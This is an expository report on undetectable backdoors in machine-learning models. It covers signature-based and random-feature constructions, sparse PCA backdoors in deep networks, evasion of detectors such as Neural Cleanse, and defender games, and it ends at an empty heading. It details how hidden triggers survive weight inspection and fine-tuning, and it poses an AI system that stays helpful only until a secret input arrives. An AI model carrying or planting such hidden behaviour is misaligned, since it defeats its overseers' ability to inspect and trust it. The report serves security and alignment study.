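# Undetectable Backdoors and Other Computationally Hidden Differences Between AI Models

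## What does it mean for two models to differ in a way no feasible test can find?

An undetectable backdoor is a change planted in a machine-learning model that makes it behave differently on special inputs but normally on all others, and that nobody can find in a realistic amount of time. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues began the formal study of such backdoors in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They proved that a dishonest trainer can plant one even if the user can read every number inside the finished model. Their proofs assume, as most of cryptography does, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm to solve. The subject belongs to computer security, but it also provides an exact test case for the philosophical question of whether there is always a fact about what an AI system wants.

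A model here is a function that takes an input, such as a loan application or an image, and returns an output. Its weights, a long list of numbers, determine which function it computes. A training algorithm sets the weights by working through examples and adjusting the numbers until the outputs are mostly right. The algorithm also uses random numbers, typically to set the starting weights, so two honest runs on the same data can produce different models. Training therefore defines a probability distribution over models, and each run draws one model from it.

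### The loan classifier

Goldwasser and colleagues introduce the problem through an example in which a bank hires an outside company, "Snoogle", to train a loan classifier. The classifier uses a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount to approve or refuse the loan. The bank holds back some past applications to test the classifier. If it gets one ordinary application in twenty wrong, a few hundred held-back cases will reveal the problem. But the test doesn't protect the bank against errors on inputs that almost never turn up by chance, and Snoogle can exploit this. It can build the classifier so that a tiny change to any application, such as to the last digits of the requested amount, forces an approval. It can then sell customers a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them which digits to change.

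In the formal version, an honest algorithm called Train returns a classifier h, whose output is +1 for one decision and −1 for the other. A dishonest algorithm called Backdoor returns a classifier h′ together with a secret string, the backdoor key. A third algorithm, Activate, uses the key to turn an application x into a nearby application x′ such that

h′(x′) = −h′(x) and ‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ.

The first condition means that the decision flips, and the second means that the change from x to x′, which is the trigger here, is no larger than a fixed bound γ. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, use a simpler definition in which the trigger is one particular input. The altered function must disagree with the original on that input and agree with it almost everywhere else. Both definitions let the attacker do more than corrupt training data. This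 extra freedom matters because a backdoor that enters only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot have cryptographic strength, as Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*.

How well a backdoor is hidden depends on what the tester can examine. With black-box access, the tester can only submit inputs and read the outputs. With white-box access, the tester gets the full description of the model, including all its weights. *Lecture 16* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026), from an MIT course, also includes the training data in white-box access. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes a customer for each kind of access. A company with no machine-learning staff hands over its data and tries out the model it gets back, which is black-box testing. A company that has the expertise but lacks the computing power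 specifies the network and training procedure, then examines the weights of the finished model, which is white-box testing.

### A fault on one secret input

Suppose a model takes strings of 128 zeros and ones as input and answers correctly on all of them except one, which its maker picked at random and kept secret. There are 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A tester with black-box access who could try 10¹⁸ inputs a second would need roughly 10¹³ years to try them all, close to eight hundred times the age of the universe. A year of testing at that speed would have about one chance in 10¹³ of finding the faulty input. But if the maker discloses the string, anyone can confirm the fault with a single query.

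Real backdoor constructions can also be hard to find but easy to confirm. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a backdoor whose key is a list of numbers, z. Someone who holds the key can prove it with two queries, one on z and one on a string of zeros. The two outputs nearly coincide, which should not happen for inputs so far apart. Exhaustive search would also find such a z, but under standard assumptions no efficient algorithm does.

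The 128-bit example works only against testers who query the program without reading it. A tester who reads the code can find the line that compares the input with a stored string, along with the string itself. Goldwasser and colleagues start with a similar construction. They split the input's coordinates into n groups and add a small circuit that checks whether the number of non-negative entries in each group is odd or even, as specified by a secret list of n bits. The circuit takes over the output only when every group matches. For any given input, the chance of this over the random choice of the list is 2⁻ⁿ, and they suggest an n of around 2048. Someone who knows the list can make any input match by flipping the sign of at most one coordinate per group. But anyone who inspects the network's structure can see the circuit. Their stronger constructions replace it with a digital-signature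 check to resist copying, or hide the secret in the random numbers used for training so that even the weights look normal.

### Feasible tests and negligible success

Ten trillion years is plainly too long, but "too long" is a judgement about one input size and one speed of machine. Cryptographers replace it with a statement about growth. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if there are constants c and k such that on problems of size n it takes at most

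c · nᵏ steps.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* presents solvability in polynomial time as the formal criterion for a feasible problem, and contrasts it with brute-force searches whose running time grows at least exponentially. An algorithm that takes n³ steps needs about two million at n = 128, and eight times as many if n doubles. A search through all strings of length n takes 2ⁿ steps, and doubling n squares that number. The criterion only approximates feasibility, since an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps meets it but is useless, while an exponential one may be practical on small problems. A theorem about polynomial time therefore describes how a tester's difficulty grows, and applying it to a particular network requires choosing specific sizes.

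The definitions allow for luck as well. A tester who guesses has some chance of guessing right, so the requirement is that this chance be *negligible*: smaller, once n is large enough, than one divided by any polynomial whatever. In symbols, a function negl(n) is negligible if

for every polynomial p there is an n₀ such that negl(n) < 1/p(n) for all n > n₀.

The function 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n⁵ is not, even though it also shrinks towards zero. Negligibility is defined this way because a tester can make many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability 1/n⁵, a tester who makes n⁵ independent attempts will probably succeed at least once, and n⁵ attempts still fit in polynomial time. If each attempt has only a negligible chance of success, the chance of succeeding at least once stays negligible after any polynomial number of attempts.

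With these two notions in hand it is possible to define what it means for two sources of models to look the same. Let Pₙ be the distribution of models that honest training returns at size n, and Qₙ the distribution that backdoored training returns. A tester A receives one model Z and outputs 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". The distributions are *computationally indistinguishable* if, for every polynomial-time A,

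| Pr[A(Z) = 1 when Z comes from Pₙ] − Pr[A(Z) = 1 when Z comes from Qₙ] | ≤ negl(n).

The quantity on the left is the tester's advantage. A tester who labels every model "backdoored" catches all the backdoored ones but has an advantage of zero, because the clean ones get the same label just as often. If a fair coin decides which distribution the model comes from, a tester with advantage a can name the right one with probability at most 1/2 + a/2. When the advantage is negligible, a tester who studies the model does almost no better than one who guesses at random. Quanta Magazine compares the situation to dice. Enough rolls will expose a loaded die, even though its results are random, but mathematicians can construct pairs of distributions that differ in important ways and are extremely hard to tell apart.

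A stricter notion of sameness drops the time limit. The statistical distance between two random objects X and Y, also known as total variation distance, is

½ · Σᵥ | Pr[X = v] − Pr[Y = v] |,

where the sum runs over all possible values v. As Goldreich (2008), in *Pseudorandom Generators*, notes, this equals the largest difference in probability that X and Y assign to any one set of values. It is the best advantage that any tester could achieve, including one with unlimited computing power. Two distributions are *statistically close* if this distance is tiny. How tiny varies between authors. The definition in Goldreich (1990), in *A Note on Computational Indistinguishability*, requires the distance to be negligible. The distance that Bogdanov and colleagues obtain between clean and backdoored models shrinks roughly like √(m/n), where n is the number of inputs to the network's first layer and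 m the smaller number of outputs. That goes to zero as n outgrows m, though not fast enough to be negligible.

Distributions that are close in the strict sense of the 1990 note are also indistinguishable to efficient testers. But distributions can be indistinguishable without being close, which makes hidden differences possible. Take a pseudorandom generator, a fast program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer one that looks random. If it stretches 128 bits to 256, it can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, a tiny fraction. The statistical distance between its output and true randomness is therefore almost 1, the largest possible value. A tester with unlimited time could tell the two apart with near certainty by running through all the seeds, but an efficient tester cannot. Goldreich proved in the 1990 note that pairs of distributions that are far apart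 yet indistinguishable, and both easy to sample from, exist if and only if pseudorandom generators do. Cryptographers believe that such generators exist but have no proof, so any backdoor whose secrecy depends on the gap between being close and being indistinguishable rests on the same unproven belief.

### Distributions of models and single models

Indistinguishability is a relation between two distributions, so Goldwasser and colleagues define an undetectable backdoor by comparing all the models Train might return with all those Backdoor might return, each weighted by its probability. Two fixed models can be told apart by a test that has their difference written into it. If they differ in their four-thousandth weight, the test can read that weight. If they behave differently only on a single 128-bit input, a short program containing that input can query the model there and report the result.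 The program is fast and never wrong about this pair. Such a test exists for every backdoored model with a working trigger.

Cryptographers met the same difficulty earlier with hash functions, which compress long strings into short ones of fixed length. There are more long strings than short ones, so at least two inputs must share an output, which is called a collision. Rogaway (2007), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, points out that for any such function a short, fast program that prints a collision must exist, namely one with the answer "hardwired in". The function is secure because nobody knows a collision and so nobody can write the program. Cryptographers traditionally get around this difficulty by picking a function at random from a family, so that an answer prepared in advance for one member is no use against another.

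Randomly chosen keys have the same effect for backdoors. If a tester fixes a list of a billion candidate triggers before the attacker draws a random 128-bit trigger, the test succeeds with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰. Each backdoored model has a quick test that exposes it, but no single quick test exposes more than a tiny fraction of them, so the tester's whole difficulty is finding the right test for a given model. *Computational Indistinguishability*, by Goldreich and Meyer, takes this separation further by showing that there are pairs of distributions that circuits can easily tell apart but no efficient probabilistic algorithm can. A circuit handles inputs of one fixed length, so its designer can build in different information for each length, whereas an algorithm must use the same finite program for all of them.

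Rogaway's remedy was to state theorems as explicit recipes that anyone who knows how to break the protocol can follow to obtain a collision. This approach suits the backdoor results. In one of the constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues, a tester who could pick out the backdoored networks could use that ability to solve problems about short vectors in high-dimensional lattices. Much of the newer cryptography depends on these problems being hard. The right test for a given network may still exist, and somebody might find it by chance, but a general method of finding such tests would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers consider infeasible.

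Because the definition compares distributions, it also needs a reference distribution of clean models. The bank can easily specify one if it prescribed the training algorithm. For a large model downloaded ready-made, there is no obvious choice, because nobody has a standard distribution over the weights that such models might have had. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) constructs one by taking a single model known to be benign, adding a calibrated amount of random noise to its weights, and treating every result as clean. It argues that clean models need not come from ordinary training, so long as any sound detector would pass them. It also requires only that a tester's advantage tend to zero, which is a weaker condition than being negligible. A claim that a backdoor is undetectable must therefore specify a reference distribution, a class of testers and a bound on their advantage.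 Changing the reference distribution can change whether a backdoor counts as undetectable. For example, if honest suppliers always rounded their weights to three decimal places, the added noise alone would mark a model as unusual.

### Ignorance, and the absence of a fact

Goldreich generalizes from these definitions in the 2008 primer, proposing that two things should count as equal whenever no efficient procedure can distinguish them. In his example, Alice tosses a coin and Bob must call it before it lands. If Bob calls while the coin is spinning, its motion already determines the outcome in principle, but he lacks accurate data and wins half the time. If instruments record the motion exactly, he has all the information he needs, but he still wins only half the time if he cannot do the calculation before the coin lands. With a fast enough computer connected to the instruments, he may win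 more often. A white-box tester who can read every weight but cannot work out in time what they imply is in much the same position as Bob with instruments and no computer. When designing algorithms, it makes sense to treat what Bob sees as random, but the definitions do not decide whether the outcome was any less determined.

The same doubt arises about goals. Suppose an AI system has been helpful in every test, and people ask whether it wants to help its users always or only until a certain input arrives. There may be a fact about which it wants that people don't know. This is *epistemic indeterminacy*, ordinary ignorance that better evidence could resolve. Or there may be no fact about which goal it has, much as there may be no fact about exactly how many grains make a heap. This is *metaphysical indeterminacy*, which evidence cannot resolve because there is nothing further to learn. A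 well-hidden backdoor doesn't fit neatly into either category. Some short test would settle whether the system has one, which suggests a fact that people happen not to know. But no polynomial-time procedure can find that test, even from a complete description of the system, so the usual advice to gather more evidence doesn't help. This report uses the term *intractable discrimination* for a difference that some test would settle but no polynomial-time test can. It may be only ignorance that would take an enormous amount of computation to resolve. If what a system wants depends in some way on what an observer could make of it, intractable discrimination may be closer to there being no fact. Or it may be a third category.

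## How can a backdoor be hidden from testers who query the model or read its weights?

A model with a fault on one secret input fools only testers who never look at its code. To fool a tester who reads every weight, an attacker has to produce weights that look like the result of honest training. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a digital signature can hide a backdoor in any classifier from testers with black-box access, who can only query the model. They also proved that tampering with the random numbers used in training can hide a backdoor from testers with white-box access, who can read the weights, but these proofs cover only two simple kinds of network.

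### The formal definition

Goldwasser and colleagues call the pair (Backdoor, Activate) from the loan example *undetectable with respect to* the honest algorithm Train if, for every data distribution, the classifiers that Backdoor returns are computationally indistinguishable from those that Train returns. The definition has a black-box version for testers who can only query the model and a white-box version for testers who can read its weights. The size n in the bound on the tester's advantage is called the security parameter. It also sets the length of the secrets, and the model's inputs must be longer than n.

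The definition lets Backdoor work in any way, but its output must be indistinguishable from Train's. Measuring accuracy on fresh examples takes polynomial time, so if Train produces accurate classifiers, Backdoor must too. Triggers must therefore be extremely rare among ordinary inputs. If Train produces poor classifiers, an undetectable Backdoor may produce equally poor ones.

### A signature check inside the classifier

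A digital signature scheme lets a person sign messages so that anyone can check who signed them. The signer generates two keys, a private one for signing and a public one for verifying. The scheme is secure if anyone without the private key has only a negligible chance of producing a new valid signature, even after obtaining signatures on many messages they chose. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

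Goldwasser and colleagues use this to put a backdoor in any classifier h. They treat the input as a string of bits with three parts: a main part w, a single bit y and a block σ of n bits. The backdoored classifier is

h′(w, y, σ) = (−1)ʸ if σ is a valid signature on (w, y),
h′(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The backdoor key is the private signing key. Its holder chooses y according to the decision they want, signs (w, y) and writes the signature into the block σ. This changes at most n + 1 bits of the input and leaves w unchanged.

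Queries cannot expose the backdoor because a tester that could detect it could also be used to forge signatures. Suppose a tester has advantage a in telling h′ from h. The two classifiers answer identically unless a query contains a valid signature, so a cannot exceed the probability that the tester submits such a query at some point. A forger can take the public verification key, build h′, run the tester on it and check each query for a valid signature. This produces a forgery with probability at least a, so a must be negligible if the signature scheme is secure.

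The same reasoning applies to someone who has both classifiers and searches for an input on which they disagree, because any such input contains a forged signature. Even the full description of h′ doesn't help, since it includes the public key but not the secret key.

The network's description does reveal that something is wrong, however, because it contains a circuit for verifying signatures, which a loan classifier has no reason to have. Choi and Wu (2026) point out in *Backdoors in ML Models* that a tester who has the weights can inspect this circuit directly. Such a tester can know that the model has a backdoor and still be unable to produce a trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues tried to make the circuit less conspicuous with a lattice-based signature scheme whose verification fits into a network only four layers deep. They thought the result would look more like a naturally trained network,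 but they could not prove that it hides anything. Later authors did hide backdoors of this general kind from white-box testers with indistinguishability obfuscation, though Bogdanov and colleagues note that the honest models in that work must contain obfuscated circuits too.

### Copied triggers and further training

A bank clerk who sees several "cleaned" loan applications might try to work out how to clean others. A backdoor is *non-replicable* if seeing such examples doesn't help with making new ones. The formal definition compares an insider, who has h′ and can request triggered versions of any inputs, with an outsider, who has only h′. Each tries to produce two nearby inputs that h′ classifies differently, and the insider may not reuse a triggered input it has already received. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient insider, some efficient outsider does as well, up to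 a negligible difference. The definition has to compare the two because many classifiers make mistakes near ordinary inputs even without a backdoor, and an outsider may be able to find these too.

The signature backdoor is non-replicable. An insider cannot sign anything new, so if it produces a successful new pair, it must be exploiting a weakness in h′ separate from the signatures. An outsider can find the same weakness. It generates a fresh pair of keys, replaces the verification key in h′ with its own, makes as many triggered examples as it wants, and runs the insider's method on them. The simpler parity check is replicable, because anyone who reads the network or studies enough examples can learn its secret list of n bits.

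Clients may also retrain a network after delivery, usually by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces a measure of error called the loss. The signature check tends to survive this. On inputs without a valid signature, the check always outputs "reject", and if it ends in a suitable threshold unit, a small change to one of its weights doesn't change that output. The gradient for those weights is then zero, so gradient descent doesn't change them.

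Goldwasser and colleagues also proved, more generally, that any network of depth d can be converted into one of depth d + 1 that computes the same function and that gradient descent cannot change, whatever the loss. The new network, which is larger by at most a constant factor, runs three copies of the old one and takes a majority vote. Changing any single weight slightly can affect at most one of the three votes, so the output stays the same and every derivative is zero. The proof relies on units that output exactly 0 or 1. The conversion protects the backdoor, but a client who tried to fine-tune the network would notice that nothing had changed. The 2022 paper left open whether the white-box backdoors can survive retraining.

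### Tampering only with the random numbers

The first white-box construction applies to *random Fourier features*, a learning method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. It produces a network with one hidden layer, whose classifier has the form

h(x) = sgn( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ).

Here sgn takes the sign of the sum, and ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the inner product of two lists of d numbers, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The training algorithm draws every entry of every gᵢ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and every bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1. It then adjusts only the output weights wᵢ to fit the data.

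The dishonest version runs the same algorithm on the same data. It differs only in how it draws the vectors gᵢ. It first picks a secret vector s, the backdoor key, and then draws each gᵢ from an altered distribution in which ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is almost certain to lie very close to a half-integer, such as 3/2 or −5/2. To activate the backdoor, the holder of the key adds s to the input. This adds roughly a half-integer to the expression inside each cosine. Multiplying a half-integer by 2π gives an odd multiple of π, and shifting a cosine by an odd multiple of π reverses its sign. Therefore

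cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x + s⟩ + bᵢ)) ≈ −cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)).

Every term in the sum changes sign, so the decision flips regardless of the output weights learned in training. The approximation could fail if the sum was already almost zero, so the theorem assumes that inputs are not too close to the decision boundary.

The trigger can be small. For any constant c, the key can have about d^(1/c) non-zero entries and length 2 · d^(1/2c). If the input has d = 1,000,000 coordinates and c = 3, the trigger changes about 100 of them and has length 20.

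The altered distribution has the nickname "Gaussian pancakes". Points from an ordinary normal distribution form a smooth round cloud. Points from the altered one lie in thin, evenly spaced layers at right angles to s, but the layers are visible only to someone who looks along the right direction. The difficulty of finding this direction comes from a problem called *Continuous Learning With Errors*, which Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang introduced in 2021. The solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a normally distributed vector. In one version of the problem, z is a uniformly random number between 0 and 1. In the other, it is

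z = γ⟨y, u⟩ + e (mod 1),

where u is a secret direction, γ is a scale factor, e is a small random error, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The task is to say which version the pairs come from. Bruna and colleagues proved that, for suitable γ and e, this is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Selecting the vectors y for which z is near 1/2 gives the pancakes that the backdoor uses.

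The lattice result is a worst-case one, because an algorithm that solved random instances of the learning problem could be converted into one that works for every lattice. The original proof uses a quantum algorithm for this conversion, so Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, cite a later, simpler proof that can rely on hardness for classical computers instead.

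If the lattice assumption holds, no efficient tester can distinguish the backdoored classifiers from honestly trained ones. If such a tester existed, someone with a batch of vectors of unknown origin could use them as the gᵢ, complete the training honestly and give the resulting network to the tester. The network would have exactly the distribution that Train produces if the vectors came from the normal distribution, and exactly the one that Backdoor produces if they came from the pancake distribution. The tester could therefore be used to determine where the vectors came from, which the lattice assumption rules out for any efficient algorithm. Seeing the training data and the output weights doesn't help the tester, because the person with the vectors can generate both without knowing s.

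A client could demand proof that the supplier ran the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data. A supplier who planted a backdoor could still give a valid proof, unless the proof also had to cover the source of the random numbers.

Unlike with the signature backdoor, anyone who obtains one input and its triggered version can reuse this backdoor. The trigger is the key itself, so they can subtract the original input from the triggered one and use the difference on every other input. Bogdanov and colleagues add that people without the key can efficiently outperform its holder at producing such misleading inputs.

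Choi and Wu describe a small change to the same construction that has the opposite effect. They make the inner products ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ close to whole numbers, so adding s to an input shifts every cosine by nearly a whole number of turns and barely changes the output. Anyone with the key can then find pairs of inputs that are far apart but produce nearly the same output.

Collins and colleagues built the sign-flipping version with ordinary scientific software and statistically compared the weights and behaviour of clean and backdoored networks. They found no detectable difference over a range of key sparsities. For most of the tests, they drew the gᵢ from an approximation of the distribution in the theorem, and the project did not cover the lattice argument. Passing a set of standard tests is also much weaker evidence of undetectability than the theorem, which covers every efficient test. The experiment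 mainly shows that the attack requires no specialized cryptographic software.

### Random ReLU networks and sparse PCA

The second white-box construction hides a different structure in a network of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The hidden units compute max(0, ⟨gᵢ, x⟩), with normally distributed gᵢ as before, and the network answers "yes" if the average of these values exceeds a threshold τ. In the backdoored version, each gᵢ is still normally distributed, but with variance 1 + θ along one secret direction ν and variance 1 in every direction perpendicular to it. The secret direction is sparse, with non-zero entries in only k of the d coordinates, where k is smaller than √d. Adding a multiple λν to an input increases the spread of the values that reach the hidden units, which raises the average and can push it over the threshold, so the backdoor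 can change a "no" to a "yes" but not the reverse.

For a normally distributed value with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average ReLU output is σ/√(2π). An input of length 1 therefore gives an average of about 0.40. If θ = 1 and λ = 2, and the input is at right angles to ν, adding the trigger raises the average to about 1.20. Adding the same vector to an input of a clean network would also raise the average, to about 0.89, because it makes the input longer. The hidden structure therefore accounts for only part of the increase in this example.

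Detecting an unusual variance along an unknown sparse direction is known as the *sparse PCA* problem, after principal component analysis, a method for finding the directions in which data vary most. Its assumed difficulty comes from a problem about graphs. In a random graph of n people, a fair coin toss decides whether each pair know each other. The problem is to tell whether k people, chosen at random, were then all made to know each other. Such a group is called a planted clique. When k is much smaller than √n, nobody knows a polynomial-time method for telling whether one has been added. If no such method exists, sparse PCA is also hard in the range of sizes that the backdoor uses.

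The planted-clique construction gives a weaker guarantee than the lattice-based one. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) observe in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the tester's advantage in the planted-clique construction tends to zero but is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* traces this to the planted-clique conjecture, which assumes only that the advantage tends to zero.

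### A tester with unlimited computing power

For the two white-box constructions, a tester with no time limit could tell clean models from backdoored ones. Goldwasser and colleagues note that polynomially many samples contain enough information to identify the pancake distribution. As a rough example, a network with 1,000 input coordinates, 1,000 hidden units and a key with 30 non-zero entries, each rounded to one of 100,000 possible values, has at most 10²⁴⁰ candidate keys. For a clean network and any one candidate s, each ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ has about one chance in 50 of falling within 0.01 of a half-integer, so the chance that all 1,000 do is about 10⁻¹⁶⁹⁹. Even if the tester tries every candidate, the chance of a false match is below 10⁻¹⁴⁰⁰, whereas in a backdoored network the true key matches.

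The weights thus contain enough information for a nearly certain verdict. Exhaustive search through 10²⁴⁰ candidates is impossible in practice, and the lattice assumption rules out any general method that runs in polynomial time. But that assumption doesn't guarantee that a key this small is safe, because methods more efficient than exhaustive search can succeed on small problems.

In the ReLU version, a tester with unlimited computing power can similarly search every set of k coordinates for a direction with too much variance. In both cases, the distributions of clean and backdoored networks are far apart in statistical distance but computationally indistinguishable. The same is true of a pseudorandom generator's output and truly random strings.

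Whether testers can detect the signature backdoor depends on whether they can read the weights or only query the model. A white-box tester can notice the verification circuit with ordinary computing power, and with unlimited power could also compute valid signatures by exhaustive search. A black-box tester doesn't know the verification key. If no fixed string is likely to be a valid signature under a randomly chosen key, a black-box tester limited to polynomially many queries will almost certainly never find one, however long they compute between queries. With enough queries, they could try every input.

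### Indistinguishable from a robust classifier

An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. Much research aims to build robust classifiers, meaning that no change below a certain size alters their decisions on the inputs they are meant for. Undetectable backdoors limit how well anyone can check for robustness.

Suppose that Train always returns robust classifiers and that a backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train. Every input to the backdoored classifier h′ then has an adversarial example, because the key holder can produce one, yet no efficient tester can tell h′ from the robust classifier h. If an efficient program for certifying robustness certifies 95% of the honest classifiers, it must also certify 95% of the backdoored ones, up to a negligible difference, and every certificate it issues for a backdoored classifier is false. An efficient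 program that never issues a false certificate must refuse to certify nearly all the honest classifiers as well.

The signature theorem applies to every training algorithm, including robust ones not yet invented, but it defeats only certifiers that work by querying the model. A certifier that reads the weights could reject any network containing a signature check. Defeating that certifier takes a white-box undetectable backdoor, and the 2022 constructions provide one only for random features. That backdoor works even if the output weights come from a training method designed for robustness, but such networks have adversarial examples even without a backdoor. Conversely, if an efficient white-box certifier reliably approves the models from some training algorithm and never approves a non-robust model, then no backdoor of this kind can be white-box undetectable with respect to that algorithm.

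Some adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimensions, as Choi and Wu explain using Talagrand's inequality. Suppose that the inputs are strings of N random bits and that a classifier gets 1% of them wrong. Then almost every string is within a few times √N bit flips of a misclassified one. For strings of a million bits, at least 98% are within 3,000 flips. A realistic standard of robustness must therefore be limited to smaller changes. The signature backdoor violates such standards too. With a 512-bit signature, its trigger changes at most 513 bits and works on every input.

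If h has no adversarial examples of its own, then h′ has one at every input, but non-replicability means that nobody without the signing key can find any of them efficiently. A user of h′ would then be safe from everyone except the key's holder and anyone who obtains triggers from them. In 2020, Garg, Jha, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody used signatures defensively, to build classifiers for which adversarial examples may exist but no efficient attacker can find them. If the user knows how large the triggers are, averaging the model's answers over randomly perturbed inputs can offer some protection without detecting the backdoor.

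### Deeper and pre-trained networks

Both white-box theorems from 2022 concern networks with a single hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and never trained. Modern image classifiers have many layers, and training adjusts nearly all of them. Work in 2025 and 2026 has brought the three constructions closer to such systems, but not always with proofs.

Signatures carry over most easily because they don't depend on the classifier's internal structure. In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) attached a signature check to image classifiers, with the message and signature hidden in the pixels. They proved that the backdoor is non-replicable and gave a similar argument for black-box undetectability. The method leaves the classifier's own weights unchanged, and therefore its accuracy on ordinary images. It doesn't hide the verification circuit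 from someone who can examine the whole system.

Ngo and colleagues also use this mechanism for protection. A model's owner can prove ownership by presenting signed images on which the model gives prearranged wrong answers. Fine-tuning the classifier doesn't remove this watermark, because the watermark doesn't depend on the classifier's weights. But it doesn't protect against a thief who trains a new model on the old one's outputs, since the new model need not contain the signature check.

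*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* extends the sparse PCA construction to trained networks with several layers. It leaves unchanged the part of the network that extracts image features and modifies the fully connected layers after it, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before. The attacker adds a weak signal to each of these layers along a different secret sparse direction. Together, the signals carry a trigger through the layers and push the output toward the attacker's chosen class. The attacker also adds random noise to hide the signals. The clean model used for comparison is the original network with only the noise added. Telling the backdoored network from this clean one is as hard as sparse PCA, provided that the number of layers stays fixed and the signal is weak enough relative to the noise. A separate argument shows that the noise alone rarely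 changes a decision, as long as the original classifier is rarely close to undecided.

Experiments tested the attack on three network designs and three image collections. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the networks assigned triggered images to the target class 93.5% to 99.6% of the time. On a collection of traffic signs with 43 classes, success rates averaged only 61% to 75% and varied widely between runs. Three existing backdoor detectors had a mean advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

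A simpler test based on accuracy may do better in some of these experiments. For the ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, the noise-only reference averaged 86.8% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points between runs, while the backdoored version averaged 78.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. A tester who flagged every network below 85% would probably separate most of the backdoored networks from the references. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes what happens as networks grow, but the theorem's guarantee did not yet hold at that size. For the vision transformer, a more recent design, the accuracies were 97.5% and 97.3%, so this test would be far less useful.

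Eggen and colleagues object to the noisy reference network because the weights of real trained models don't have that distribution, and their own method doesn't use it. A trained classifier must already contain internal directions that separate its classes, and their backdoor amplifies one of these instead of adding a random direction. They tested it on ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, using CIFAR-10 and three collections of medical images. Across 16 pairs of source and target classes, the backdoored models misclassified triggered images as intended 85% to 100% of the time, and the detector Neural Cleanse flagged none of the backdoors.

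Some of that success did not come from the backdoor, because the same triggered images also misled the clean models, in some cases almost as often. For one pair of tissue types, the success rate was 96% on the clean vision transformer and 100% on the backdoored one. For one pair of blood-cell types, it was 0% on the clean model and 89% on the backdoored one, so the change to the weights accounted for nearly all of the success there.

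This last method is only conjectured to be undetectable. The sparse PCA proof requires a random secret direction and weights with a known distribution, and this method has neither. A tester can estimate the direction, because it comes from the boundary between two classes. Eggen and colleagues argue that this estimate still wouldn't be enough to detect the backdoor, because ordinary training also produces strong directions, and a tester without a clean copy of the model can't easily tell which ones an attacker has amplified. They expect that a proof would require a mathematical description of the weights that training produces, which nobody has yet.

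## Can two models be told apart if they differ on a single input?

In the 128-bit example, once the maker had disclosed the secret string, a tester needed only one query to confirm the fault because the tester already knew the right answer. Christiano and colleagues studied testers who have no independent source of right answers. They proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that for programs in general, a tester limited to polynomial time can have the full model and the one suspicious input, run the model on it, and still be unable to tell whether an attacker changed the output. They also proved that detection is possible for simpler classes of function and for testers with unlimited computing power.

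### A game with a random trigger

The results concern a game between an attacker and a defender, who plays the part of the tester. Every function in the game takes a string of n bits, returns 0 or 1, and belongs to a class F that both players know, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks a probability distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.
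2. Chance draws an input t from D. This is the trigger.
3. The attacker picks an altered function g from F.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input x, or g with the trigger t. The defender must say which.

The altered function has to satisfy two conditions:

g(t) ≠ f(t), and Pr[g(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε for x drawn from D.

The tolerance ε limits how often g may differ from f on ordinary inputs. If the attacker breaks either condition, the defender wins whenever the coin selects g. The defender gets the complete description of the selected function and can run it on random inputs from D. The class F is *ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ* if some method lets the defender win with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

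Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether a tester can recognize a backdoored model without being shown any particular input. The defender here is more like a company that checks each input to a deployed model as it arrives. This should be easier, since the defender never has to search for the trigger.

If the attacker could choose the trigger, however, even a defender with unlimited computing power could do no better than guess. Suppose each function outputs 1 on a single special string and 0 on every other input. The attacker picks a random trigger t, lets f be the function whose special string is t, and lets g be one with a different random special string. The two disagree on only two of the 2ⁿ inputs, and in effect the attacker has removed an existing backdoor at t instead of adding one. Whichever function the coin selects, the defender sees a function with a random special string and an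 unrelated random input.

The same trick would work if the trigger were drawn at random but the attacker saw it before choosing f, which is why the attacker must choose f first. When f is chosen first and D is uniform, the trigger t almost never equals f's special string, so the attacker must choose the g whose special string is t. The defender then wins almost every time by checking whether the function outputs 1 on the given input.

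### Relearning the function and taking a vote

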